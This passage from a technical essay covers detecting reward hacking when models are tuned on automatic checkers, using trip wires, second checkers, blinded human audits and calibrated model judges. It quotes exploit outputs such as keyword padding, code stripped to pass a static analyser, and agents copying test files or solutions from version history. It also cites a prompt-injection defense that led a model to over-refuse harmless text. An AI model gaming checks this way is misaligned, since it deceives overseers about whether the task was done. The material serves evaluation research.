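Shortcuts can enter DPO only through the chosen answers, so the risk depends heavily on which model wrote them. If a developer had GPT-5 Nano answer the 250 hardest train tasks and selected the chosen answers with the original checker, the checker would accept about 192 answers, of which 184 would be shortcuts. DPO would then train on pairs in which about 19 of every 20 chosen answers avoid the task. If the source model never took shortcuts, the same checker would not add any to the training pairs.

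DPO can teach a model to rely on a superficial cue. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a defense against prompt injection that used DPO on 30,000 preference examples, each pairing a safe response with one that carried out the attack. The model learned to react to certain trigger words in a security-related context, and it also refused harmless content that contained them. That failure came from the preference pairs rather than from a faulty checker.

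Because DPO's training data is fixed in advance, a developer can look for shortcuts before training by running the changed checker on all the chosen answers. If it rejects many of them, the model would be trained on false passes. Removing those pairs is sensible, but the changed checker is then no longer independent because it was used to select the training data, and the evaluator will need another one for the final test.

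### Trip wires

Ordinary test prompts may give a model few chances to use a particular shortcut. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts called trip wires, which invite known shortcuts. One asks for the title of a blog post in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as an example of the format. A checker that tests only for the brackets will accept a response that copies the example. The trip wire has a separate detector that checks for this copying.

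The other shortcuts they target are dummy list entries, copied section markers, and repetition to reach a required count, as in "p p p". They measure the share of trip-wire prompts on which the response matches at least one pattern listed for that prompt. They kept the prompts and detectors out of the reward so that the model couldn't learn to evade them. Unlike a changed checker, this test needs new outputs, and it measures whether the model used a shortcut rather than whether it complied.

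Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. When the reward came only from programs, the share of exploiting responses peaked at 65.74%. They then added IntentCheck, a language model that judges whether a response does what the user wanted, and gave a reward only if IntentCheck and the ordinary checks all accepted the response. They report that IntentCheck lowered the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, but they don't make clear whether 14.53% is the untrained model's rate, so the two figures can't be used as a before-and-after comparison.

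IFEval scores did not reveal that training without IntentCheck could produce responses that ignored the task. A model trained this way scored 90.0%, higher than any of the models trained with IntentCheck, including one with 32 billion parameters. In one example from training without IntentCheck, the prompt asked for the sentiment of a restaurant review, in capitals and with at least two phrases in italics. The model wrote "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY", which meets both formatting requirements but doesn't give the review's sentiment.

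Guo and colleagues also tried DPO on the same training prompts, partly because it might be safer. They sampled 64 answers per prompt, but only 20% of the prompts produced a usable pair, and the IFEval score fell from 72.6% to 71.5%. Eight rounds of DPO with new answers each time ended at 72.6%, the same score as before training. They don't report trip-wire rates for these models, which would have been the most direct evidence on whether DPO teaches such shortcuts. Even so, the models would have been a weak test of successful DPO, because they didn't improve on IFEval.

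The refund company could write its own trip wires, such as a prompt that asks for a response using "refund" three times and adds "(refund, refund, refund)" as a reminder. It should also run them on the starting model, because that model may already copy such text. A low match rate shows only that the listed patterns are rare. A match isn't always an exploit, since a user who wants a reusable email template may need "[name]" left unchanged.

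### Secure code under other checkers

Research on secure code generation has repeatedly tested models against a second checker. The first checker is usually a static analyser, a program such as CodeQL that reads code without running it and flags known insecure patterns. Code that does nothing will pass this check. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example where a method for making a model's code safer removed everything except an import and a function declaration. In another example, CodeQL did not flag vulnerable code.

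*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) rescored three such methods, counting a program only if every analyser accepted it and it passed functional tests, which run the code to see whether it works.

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure according to all analysers, and working |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | 54.6% | 10.2% |
| Sven | 66.3% | 7.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 15.5% |

None of the three methods uses DPO. The table also combines two changes, because the new score adds more analysers and requires working code. The requirement for working code accounts for much of the fall, as between 37% and 60% of the outputs didn't work. So the difference between 54.6% and 10.2% isn't the share of SafeCoder's programs that CodeQL wrongly classified as secure, since many of them may have been secure but didn't work.

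*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) separates the two questions better. It calculates one score for programs that work and trigger no alert from either of two analysers, and another for programs that work and pass security tests, which attack the running code. Because both scores require working code, a gain on the first without a similar gain on the second points to a problem with the analysers' verdicts.

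For preference tuning, the closest evidence concerns ProSec, a method that trains on preferences between secure and insecure code. *PurpCode* (2025) found that ProSec greatly improved its base model's scores on two security benchmarks, CyberSecEval and CodeLMSec, but worsened its score by a factor of 2.4 on CWEval, which requires code to be both secure and working. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) explains that the first two benchmarks use static analysis and don't check whether the code works, while CWEval runs it. A model that had learned to avoid alerts at the expense of the task would show this pattern. But the benchmarks also contain different problems, so the comparison didn't hold the outputs fixed, and a loss of coding ability would produce much the same pattern.

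A narrower training signal might reduce the damage. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces Localized Preference Optimization, which uses information about which parts of the code make one version preferable. This should leave the model fewer irrelevant differences to learn. To test this, an evaluator would save the outputs from before and after tuning and score both sets separately with a second analyser, functional tests and security tests.

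### When the second checker is wrong

If two checkers disagree about an output, the second may be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often that happens on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, and a related project supplies about a hundred more. While training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the original tests, Zhang collected the 2,821 outputs that passed those tests but failed the additional ones. A full audit confirmed only 47.6% of these as wrong code, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. For two other models the figures were 45.4% and 62.8%. An evaluator who treated every rejection as a real error would have counted roughly twice as many false passes as there were.

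The study also shows why the starting model's outputs need the same scoring. The original tests overstated the model's success by 8.37 points, but the models didn't learn to exploit the tests' errors in 400 steps. The share of false passes was already at its usual level in the first training steps and didn't grow, and the untrained models produced the same wrong programs. On problems outside the training set, a model trained on the additional tests ended up only 0.20 points ahead. Without these comparisons, the 8.37-point gap could easily be mistaken for the result of learning to exploit the tests. In the train experiment, by contrast, the gap was absent at first and then grew.

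Checkers differ in which errors they make. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a program that compared final answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Small changes in settings can matter as much as the type of checker. Two configurations of one maths-checking library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of correct answers.

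Before using a changed checker, the team should run it on outputs already known to be good or bad. The good outputs should vary in style and length, and the bad ones should include each suspected shortcut. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, every CWEval task comes with two working reference programs, one secure and one insecure. If the checker is a language model, the bad outputs should also include nonsense. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi cover, meaningless replies such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase got past Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and past GPT-4o 14.6%. Using several models as judges helps less than it seems to, because they make the same mistakes. Another study found that nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

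The results on known outputs allow a rough correction:

s = (r − f) / (c − f)

Here r is the share of passing outputs that the changed checker rejects, f is the share of known-good outputs it rejects, and c is the share of known-bad outputs it rejects. s estimates the share of passing outputs that are false passes. Suppose 400 of the tuned model's outputs passed the training checker and the changed checker rejects 60 of them, so r is 15%. If it also rejects 10 of 200 known-good outputs and 90% of the known-bad ones, f is 5% and s is 10/85, or about 12%. The estimate is then about 47 false passes, not 60. With only 200 known-good outputs, the true value of f could plausibly be from 3% to 9%, which puts the number of false passes between about 30 and 55.

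The correction assumes that the known-good outputs resemble the model's own. If tuning has made the answers longer, a checker that splits sentences badly will wrongly reject compliant answers more often than it did in the trial. It is safer to take known-good examples from both the starting and tuned models' outputs and estimate f separately for each model.

Outputs that only the second checker accepts also need attention, because they may reveal false fails in the first. Both checkers can be wrong even when they agree. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) ran CodeQL on 56 programs and got two alerts, both false. One cause was that CodeQL couldn't distinguish a buffer of zeros waiting for random data from a fixed secret value. It also missed two critical flaws that a specialized analyser found. To guard against both kinds of mistake, *Understanding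 and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) manually inspected 40 outputs, balanced between those CodeQL flagged and those it didn't. The refund company can test its own checkers in the same way by having people judge all the disputed answers, or a random sample if there are too many, along with some that both checkers accepted.

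## Having people audit the outputs that pass

A changed checker detects only the shortcuts its author thought of. To find the others, people have to read outputs. They should start with the ones that passed, because the checker counts false passes as successes and leaves them off the list of failures.

Moya and colleagues set up an extreme case of this. They gave a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, sequences of digits to replace according to given rules, but their checker tested only the last two digits of each answer. Every prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers, of which 30% were correct and another 30% were wrong but passed the checker. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

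They then added audits that revealed whether accepted answers were correct, and the training method used the results to push the model away from false passes. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers brought correctness to 95.2%, only two points below the 97.2% reached by auditing all of them. Auditing half also raised correctness and reduced false passes. Human audits would probably achieve less, since these labels contained no mistakes. The result also depends on reinforcement learning, where each round's audits can correct the next. With DPO, the nearest equivalent is to audit the chosen answers before training.

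The starting model needs an audit as well. In a simulation with a much simpler model, Moya and colleagues varied the share of false passes among accepted answers at the start of training. Correctness improved when the share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

### People reviewing code that passed its tests

The best-documented human audits are of code, where the checker is a set of tests. They show how much tests can miss. They didn't compare models before and after preference tuning, so they don't show whether tuning makes the problem worse.

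METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small audit by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches (proposed code changes), including four that had passed. None of the four was ready to use. All lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

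In a later study, METR (2026) recruited four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted. They weren't told which patches came from people. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to avoid counting the reviewers' ordinary strictness against the models. A model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, METR concluded that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

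The rejection rate overstates how often the tests were wrong. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Many of the rejected patches were not false passes, because a patch that solves the problem has done the task even if its code is clumsy.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier audits that relied on people. SWE-Bench+ excluded patches that had passed only because the tests were weak or the solution had leaked, which cut one agent's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. PatchDiff looked for patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. Reviewers couldn't decide about most of the patches they examined and could confirm only 28.6% as wrong. A rating form therefore needs a "can't tell" option.

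### Drawing the sample

The audit begins with random samples of passing outputs from the starting model and the tuned model, say 200 from each. If the team has trained a violation-free control, it should sample that model too. Random sampling matters because people who choose freely will pick outputs that are short or look odd. Even if a sample of 200 contains no false passes, their true share among passing outputs could still be as high as about 1.5%. In the digit experiment, ten outputs would have been more than enough to reveal the problem.

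The team then draws a separate sample from the prompts that the starting model failed and the tuned model passes. Tuning added these passes, so a shortcut learned during tuning is most likely to show up there. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that fit this pattern, though it compares successive commercial models, not one model before and after tuning. On one coding benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 49 of the compared tasks, and its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 36 of those. Language-model judges found that Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 tasks that only it passed, compared with 24 of the 36 that both passed.

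The team must exclude the separate sample when estimating how common false passes are, because it chose that sample from outputs where false passes are likely. It must also exclude any outputs it added because a changed checker rejected them.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an output. The team can shuffle the outputs and remove traces unrelated to the task, as METR did with leftover debugging files. METR also arranged the reviews in rounds so that a maintainer never saw two patches for the same problem in one round, and found no sign that earlier reviews affected later ones. Even with these steps, a rater may recognize the tuned model by its longer answers.

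It also helps to mix in about 50 answers known to comply, for the same reason that METR included human patches. If raters reject 2 of the 50, their mistakes alone could explain a false-pass share of 4%.

### What the raters decide

Raters answer two questions about each output: whether it obeys the constraint as the user meant it, and whether it does the task. The output "The money will arrive on Friday. Refund refund refund." answers the customer's question but doesn't use the keyword meaningfully. The flower-shop output described earlier repeats its required keywords but contains no attempt at the sales problem. Both are false passes, but a single overall rating would hide the difference between them. It would also encourage raters to mark down answers for dull style, which neither question covers.

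Two people should rate every output independently, and the team should report how often they agree. Raw agreement can look high just because most outputs are fine, so it's usual to add Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

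In a check by Luo and colleagues, two raters labelled 39 agent runs as legitimate or not and agreed on 34 of them, or 87%. They would have agreed on about 83% by chance, so kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply that the raters agreed on only one run in the less common category. The same rater was harsher in all five disagreements. This pattern usually means the raters understand the instructions differently, and they can often fix it by discussing a few practice outputs before the audit.

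### From 20 points to 13

Suppose the automatic pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, and the raters settle their disagreements on 200 passing outputs from each model. The table shows 95% intervals.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pass rate | 60% | 80% |
| False passes among 200 audited | 8 | 24 |
| Share of passes that are false | 4% (about 2% to 8%) | 12% (about 8% to 17%) |
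| Audited compliance | 57.6% | 70.4% |

Audited compliance is the pass rate multiplied by the share of passes that are genuine, so before tuning it is 60% × 0.96, or 57.6%. Tuning raises the pass rate by 20 points but audited compliance by only about 13. The other 7 points are additional false passes, which grew from 2.4% of all outputs to 9.6%. With samples of this size, the uncertainty range for the gain in audited compliance is roughly 9 to 17 points, and this doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

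The separate sample helps show where the false passes are concentrated. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the tuned model passes 260 that the starting model failed. If the raters read 100 of those outputs and find 30 false passes, there are probably about 78 among the 260. At the overall rate of 12%, about 96 of the tuned model's 800 passes are false, which leaves about 18 among the 540 prompts that both models pass. About 30% of the new passes are therefore false, compared with 3% of the passes on prompts that both models pass. Pooling the two samples would have given 54 false passes in 300 outputs, or 18%, which overstates the overall rate.

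This calculation leaves out false fails, where the checker rejects an output that complies. If a tenth of the failing outputs from before tuning and a tenth of those from after it actually complied, the earlier figure would rise by 4 points and the later one by 2, and the gain would shrink to about 11 points. Raters can check for false fails by reading a smaller sample of failures. METR had its maintainers look at 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected valid work.

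### Shortcuts, weak checkers and ambiguous rules

The raters also need to record why each false pass got through, because the remedy depends on the cause. "Refund refund refund" is a shortcut. An answer that passes because the checker counts "non-refundable" as "refund" may be an ordinary mistake that a weak checker missed. In other cases the rule is ambiguous. If the limit is 100 words and an answer has 98 plus a six-word sign-off, a checker that skips sign-offs will pass it, but the wording of the rule doesn't settle whether it should.

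Luo and colleagues had language models examine 3,810 passing runs by agents on five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test. An unearned pass is a "violation" only if there is evidence that the agent had a concrete way around the task, knowingly chose to use it, and affected or meant to affect the grade. In one violation, an agent that was supposed to write tests for a program fetched the project's own test file from the internet, asked for its exact text and reproduced its expected values. Another agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading rules required an existing one. They classify that pass as unearned but not as a violation, since the agent did nothing to mislead the grader.

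Yao and colleagues used language models to audit 4,487 passing attempts at coding tasks, and they treated ambiguous rules separately. In one task, the agent had to let users name an output file, but the instructions didn't make clear what should happen if the file's path contained a colon. Many patches couldn't handle such paths, and no test covered them. Yao and colleagues blame the prompt for this and don't count it against the agent. They do count a patch from another task, where the tests required a compressed file to be smaller than an earlier one. The patch shrank the file by cutting data off the end, which made it unreadable.

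Raters can find evidence of intent in an agent's log, but rarely in a short written answer. For text, the team can instead compare how often a pattern occurs in the two random samples. If keyword padding appears in 1% of the starting model's passes and 9% of the tuned model's, then regardless of what the raters think about intent, something in the tuning encouraged it.

The calculation above counts both shortcuts and mistakes that a weak checker missed as false passes. After finding a shortcut, the team should search the chosen answers in its training pairs for the same pattern and remove those pairs before tuning again. If the checker was weak, the team should rewrite its code. If a rule is ambiguous, it's fairest to report compliance under both readings and reword the rule before the next round.

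How often models take shortcuts also depends on what they can access. Luo and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 committed violations on 24% of the tasks they compared, Fable 5 on 73% and Fable 5.1 on 11%. Many violations involved copying the solution from the project's version history, and the runs differed in whether agents could reach that history or the internet. An audit that compares models before and after tuning has to give both versions the same access.

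### False alarms

Auditors can be wrong too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) rechecks an earlier result. Rajan had asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the problem, and it appeared to succeed on 14 of 49 tasks. Rajan then compared the patches with the reference solution and found that on 3 of the 14, the only passing patches were the correct fix, in one case with "return" written as "return None". Excluding those 3 lowered the share of exploitable tasks from 28.6% to 22.4%.

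Rajan also audited data used to fine-tune an open coding model. The data consisted of attempts that had passed the developers' tests, and developers often select chosen answers for preference tuning in the same way. Of 873 attempts, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a case described in the task. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear, which lowered the estimate of wrong fixes to 6.9%. Many of the harmless ones differed only in details such as ordering or formatting. No person labelled any of these cases, but a second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 others wrong. The estimate is therefore 6.4% if it counts only attempts that both models judged wrong, and 10.5% if it counts those that either did.

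The standard for a false pass can affect an audit's result more than anything else. On DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from a later version of the benchmark and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The patches came from different models, and Rajan calls the count a lower bound. But 542 of the patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. The count fell from 542 to 12 nearly all because Rajan required three model reviews to agree that the difference was a real error. The team should write down its standard, with examples, before anyone starts rating.

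A rater can check an objection much as Rajan checked patches. Before recording a false pass, the rater states the objection as a general rule and applies it to an answer already known to comply. If the rule rejects that answer, the objection is probably wrong. An objection based on the earlier rule that counted sentences containing "refund" would fail this check.

An objection to one output shouldn't automatically count against others. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper audit that wrote tests for a few patches and ran them on all the other patches for the same task. It rejected 1,863 passing attempts, while individual audits of the same attempts rejected 1,265. The individual audits confirmed only about half of the cheaper audit's rejections. Yao and colleagues mainly blame ambiguous prompts for the disagreement, since a doubtful objection to one patch could cause dozens of others to be rejected.

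### Model judges as a cheaper substitute

A language model can read every passing output at low cost and rank the outputs by how suspicious they look, so that people read the worst ones first. The team can use it this way without first measuring how often it is wrong, because a person makes the final decision and the model's mistakes do limited harm. The team shouldn't use the model's verdicts to calculate audited compliance until it has measured that error rate.

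The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The judges used by Luo and colleagues gave the same label as the human raters in all 31 cases where the two raters agreed on one of three labels. But those were probably the easier cases, since the raters disagreed on the other eight. In another part of Rajan's study, a model judged whether new tests, also written by a language model, would catch known bad patches. Running the tests settled 61 of its "yes" verdicts, of which 31 were correct. Of the 30 wrong verdicts, 14 were on tests that rejected the correct solution and 16 were on tests that accepted the bad patch.

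A judge can distort the comparison between two models even if its error rates are the same for both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. This judge would pass 66% of answers when 60% comply and 78% when 80% comply, so a real gain of 20 points would appear as 12.

The correction is the one already given for changed checkers, s = (r − f) / (c − f), where r, f and c are now the shares of passing outputs, good outputs and false passes that the judge flags. Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate the uncertainty, which comes from the human labels as well as from the outputs the judge reads. In the same letters, their formula is:

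variance of s = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − s)² · f(1 − f)/m_good + s² · c(1 − c)/m_bad ] / (c − f)²

n is the number of outputs the judge reads, and m_good and m_bad are the numbers of good outputs and false passes that people have labelled. Suppose the company's judge reads all 3,840 passing outputs from the tuned model and flags 15% of them. Among the 200 that people audited, it flags 20 of the 24 false passes and 9 of the 176 good outputs. The corrected share of false passes is 12.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 17%.

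The 200 human ratings alone gave almost exactly the same result, so having the judge read thousands more outputs added practically nothing. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels used to estimate f and c. If the judge had flagged 23 of the 24 false passes and only 2 of the good outputs, the interval would have been about half as wide. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for the less accurate judge in their example, an interval narrower than ten points can require about 200 human labels, however many outputs the judge reads. They suggest first labelling about ten outputs of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

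As with changed checkers, each model needs its own calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the main risk of sharing one calibration as differences in the judge's accuracy between models, and warns that small calibration sets give unstable corrections. The starting model's audit found only eight false passes, too few to measure what share the judge catches, so the raters would have to label more of that model's outputs. They can't look for more false passes only among outputs the judge has flagged, because the judge would then appear to catch every one of them.

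The human labels will also contain mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibration against such labels measures the judge's agreement with the raters rather than its accuracy. The team can correct for this if it knows the raters' error rates and if people and the judge make their mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful for fluent answers that look compliant at a glance, since these could fool both.

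## Tracking requirements that training never scored

Changed checkers and human audits show whether outputs that pass actually meet the constraints. But users also want things that no constraint mentions, such as a correct answer in a sensible tone, and a model can get worse at these while it meets every constraint. The evaluator therefore lists such requirements before training, keeps them out of the training signal, and measures them alongside the trained score at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). Testing only the finished model can reveal a loss, but not when it began or whether an earlier checkpoint had most of the gain in the trained score without it.

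### Writing the list

The refund company's list might look like this:

| Requirement | Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | share of answers that contain the fact the customer asked for | required keywords and little else |
| Accuracy | share of answers that match the order records | right format, wrong amount |
| Length | median number of words when the prompt sets no limit | a large change in either direction |
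| Tone | ratings by people or a model judge | curt or gushing answers |
| Permitted help | share of answerable questions the assistant doesn't decline | more refusals, fewer violations |

For an agent, the last row becomes a count of the permitted actions it takes, which would have shown that Yu's airline agent had stopped changing bookings. The team should write the list first because, among dozens of measures picked afterwards, a few will have fallen by chance. It should also set a limit on how far each measure may fall, such as the two points the sample plan allowed for correct answers.

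Each measure needs prompts with constraints, to show whether the model neglects the task in order to comply, and prompts without them, to show whether the damage has spread to ordinary requests.

As with held-out constraints, a requirement is no longer independent once the team uses it to decide when to stop training. The team can leave part of the list unscored until it has chosen a model, then score all the saved checkpoints on that part.

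### More constraints met, worse answers

The best evidence concerns answer quality, and nearly all of it comes from RLVR. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example from IFBench, which gives full credit to any response that passes its programs. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that three model judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." This response passed, but the judges gave it 2.00.

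In each of three pairs of OLMo 3 models, consisting of a DPO model and its RLVR successor, the RLVR model satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but gave worse answers. The DPO models were only the starting point for the later training, so this doesn't show that DPO is the safer way to train on constraints. The later training also covered tasks other than constraints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint checkers.

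In controlled runs, Yoon and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B and two Qwen3 models with GRPO, running each Qwen model both with and without reasoning before the answer. The reward was the share of constraints that the checkers accepted. Averaged over the five settings, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. The training constraints came from IFEval and IFTrain, so the runs were a success when judged on constraint types left out of training. But answer quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

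Some loss of quality is expected because the judge rated each answer against the request without its constraint, so an answer could lose points for an oddity that the user had asked for. That could explain part of the 2.05-point drop on prompts that the starting model failed and the trained model passed. It is a poor explanation for the 1.26-point drop on prompts that both models passed, because the starting model had already met the same constraints with better answers. One task was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The starting model explained the function in three sentences and scored 7, while the trained model replied "config" and scored 1.

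The runs also provide evidence on constraints that programs can't check. ComplexBench, which uses a model as the grader, scores format, wording, meaning and usefulness separately. After training on the checkers' reward, Tülu 3 gained 3.9 points on format, the category closest to the training constraints, but lost 4.3 on wording, 4.4 on meaning and 8.9 on usefulness. Across all five settings and three such benchmarks, training improved only 14 of 45 scores. The larger Qwen model did better when it reasoned first, improving on six of its nine scores.

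### What the checker's reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y an answer. The developer wants answers that are probable given both the request and the constraint, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into parts:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest value of

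log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

Here p(c | y, x) is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, and the checker's verdict stands in for it. p(y | x) is the likelihood of the answer given the request alone. "Config" is a very unlikely reply to a request to explain a function, so its p(y | x) is very low. But the checker's reward leaves out p(y | x), so "config" gets the same reward as a full explanation.

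Simply adding an answer's likelihood under the starting model to the reward doesn't work. When Yoon and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a bonus that grew with this likelihood, the model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

Their correction, called CALIF, rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a certain range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. It then calculates the average log-likelihood per token of both answers, given the request alone. Call the result ℓ₀ for the answer to the constrained prompt and ℓ₁ for the other, which is usually higher. The reward for a new answer then depends on its own likelihood, calculated in the same way:

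| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | the checker's reward |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | the checker's reward, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above ℓ₁ | zero |

An answer earns the bonus if it meets at least one constraint and fits the request at least as well as the starting model's constrained answer did. An answer that is suspiciously predictable earns nothing. Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter under GRPO, because when all the answers pass, the bonus alone determines which ones become more likely.

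Averaged over the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.6. It improved 40 of the 45 scores on the other benchmarks. Its gain in constraint satisfaction was 43% as large as the gain from the checkers' reward alone, so a developer who tracked only constraint satisfaction would have rejected the better model.

Yoon and colleagues also tested variations on Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning. For the row on staying close to the starting model, they made a standard reinforcement learning penalty 50 times stronger.

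| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 4.0 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.4% | 2.2 | 152 |
| Checkers, with a stronger penalty for leaving the starting model | 23.0% | 4.0 | not given |
| Checkers plus a likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.9 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.2 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.5 | 780 |
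| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.0 | 550 |

The stronger penalty protected quality by preventing almost all of the improvement. The table also shows why length needs both a minimum and a maximum, since the two worst quality scores came from answers about a third of the original length and answers more than three times as long as the original.

In preference tuning, a checker's labels omit the same term because they depend only on its verdict. The damage may be smaller under DPO because its pairs are fixed, but these experiments didn't test that. A developer can check for the problem before training by calculating the likelihood of the chosen and rejected answers given the request alone. If the chosen answers are clearly less likely, they may comply with the constraints but do the task less well.

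### Adding quality to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off in 2025. Their GRPO-trained Tülu 3 model gained 19 points on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The harm was therefore not limited to prompts with checkable constraints. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by only about one point, so an evaluator who tracked maths as the unscored requirement would have noticed little of the decline.

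Their remedy was to combine the checker's reward V with a score S from a reward model trained on preferences:

- if V is above 0 and S is above 7, the reward is V + 1
- if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less, the reward is V − 0.5
- if V is 0, the reward is 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. With one constraint worth one point, the reward is 2 for a good answer that passes, 0.5 for a poor answer that passes and 0 for any answer that fails. This encourages good answers, but an empty answer that passes still gets a higher reward than a good answer that fails.

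| Tülu 3 model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers' reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Mixed reward | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward preserved most of the AlpacaEval score. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in constraint following as slight, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Other settings may also differ between the runs, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

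*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* reports a similar failure in Russian-language models. In one example, the instructions required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies. After GRPO training on the checkers' reward, the model wrote only the seven letters, each on its own line.

The developers adopted the mixed reward but gave each prompt its own threshold, the average reward-model score of eight answers to that prompt from a much larger model. A single threshold can be too easy for some prompts and out of reach for others. Their final 32-billion-parameter model for following constraints improved from 78.7% to 82.7% on a Russian version of IFEval. Its score on a public test of general answer quality rose from 92.5 to 94.9, but its score on a test built from the company's own requests fell from 66.0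 to 64.3, a drop the public test alone would not have shown.

Adding quality to the reward makes it a measured requirement, so the model can exploit that measure too. In a separate run that rewarded only the reward model's score, the company's model raised its reward by asking itself extra questions and answering them. Yoon and colleagues found another side effect when they let Tülu 3 judge its own answers during training. The share of FollowBench prompts on which it met every constraint fell from 65.3% to 60.3%. A developer who adds a quality judge to the reward therefore needs a different measure of quality for tracking, and people should rate some of the answers.

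### Longer answers and refusals after preference tuning

Much less is known about these side effects in preference tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report AlpacaEval scores for the DPO models in their matched comparison, so the comparison doesn't show whether DPO's smaller gains came with a smaller loss of quality.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model met 76.5% of individual constraints on the Russian IFEval before DPO on constraint data and 75.0% after it. Its answers became about 1.5 times as long. Reinforcement learning on the checkers' reward shortened answers instead, as the acrostic example suggests. An evaluator who expects the same side effects from both methods could watch for short answers and miss the padding from DPO.

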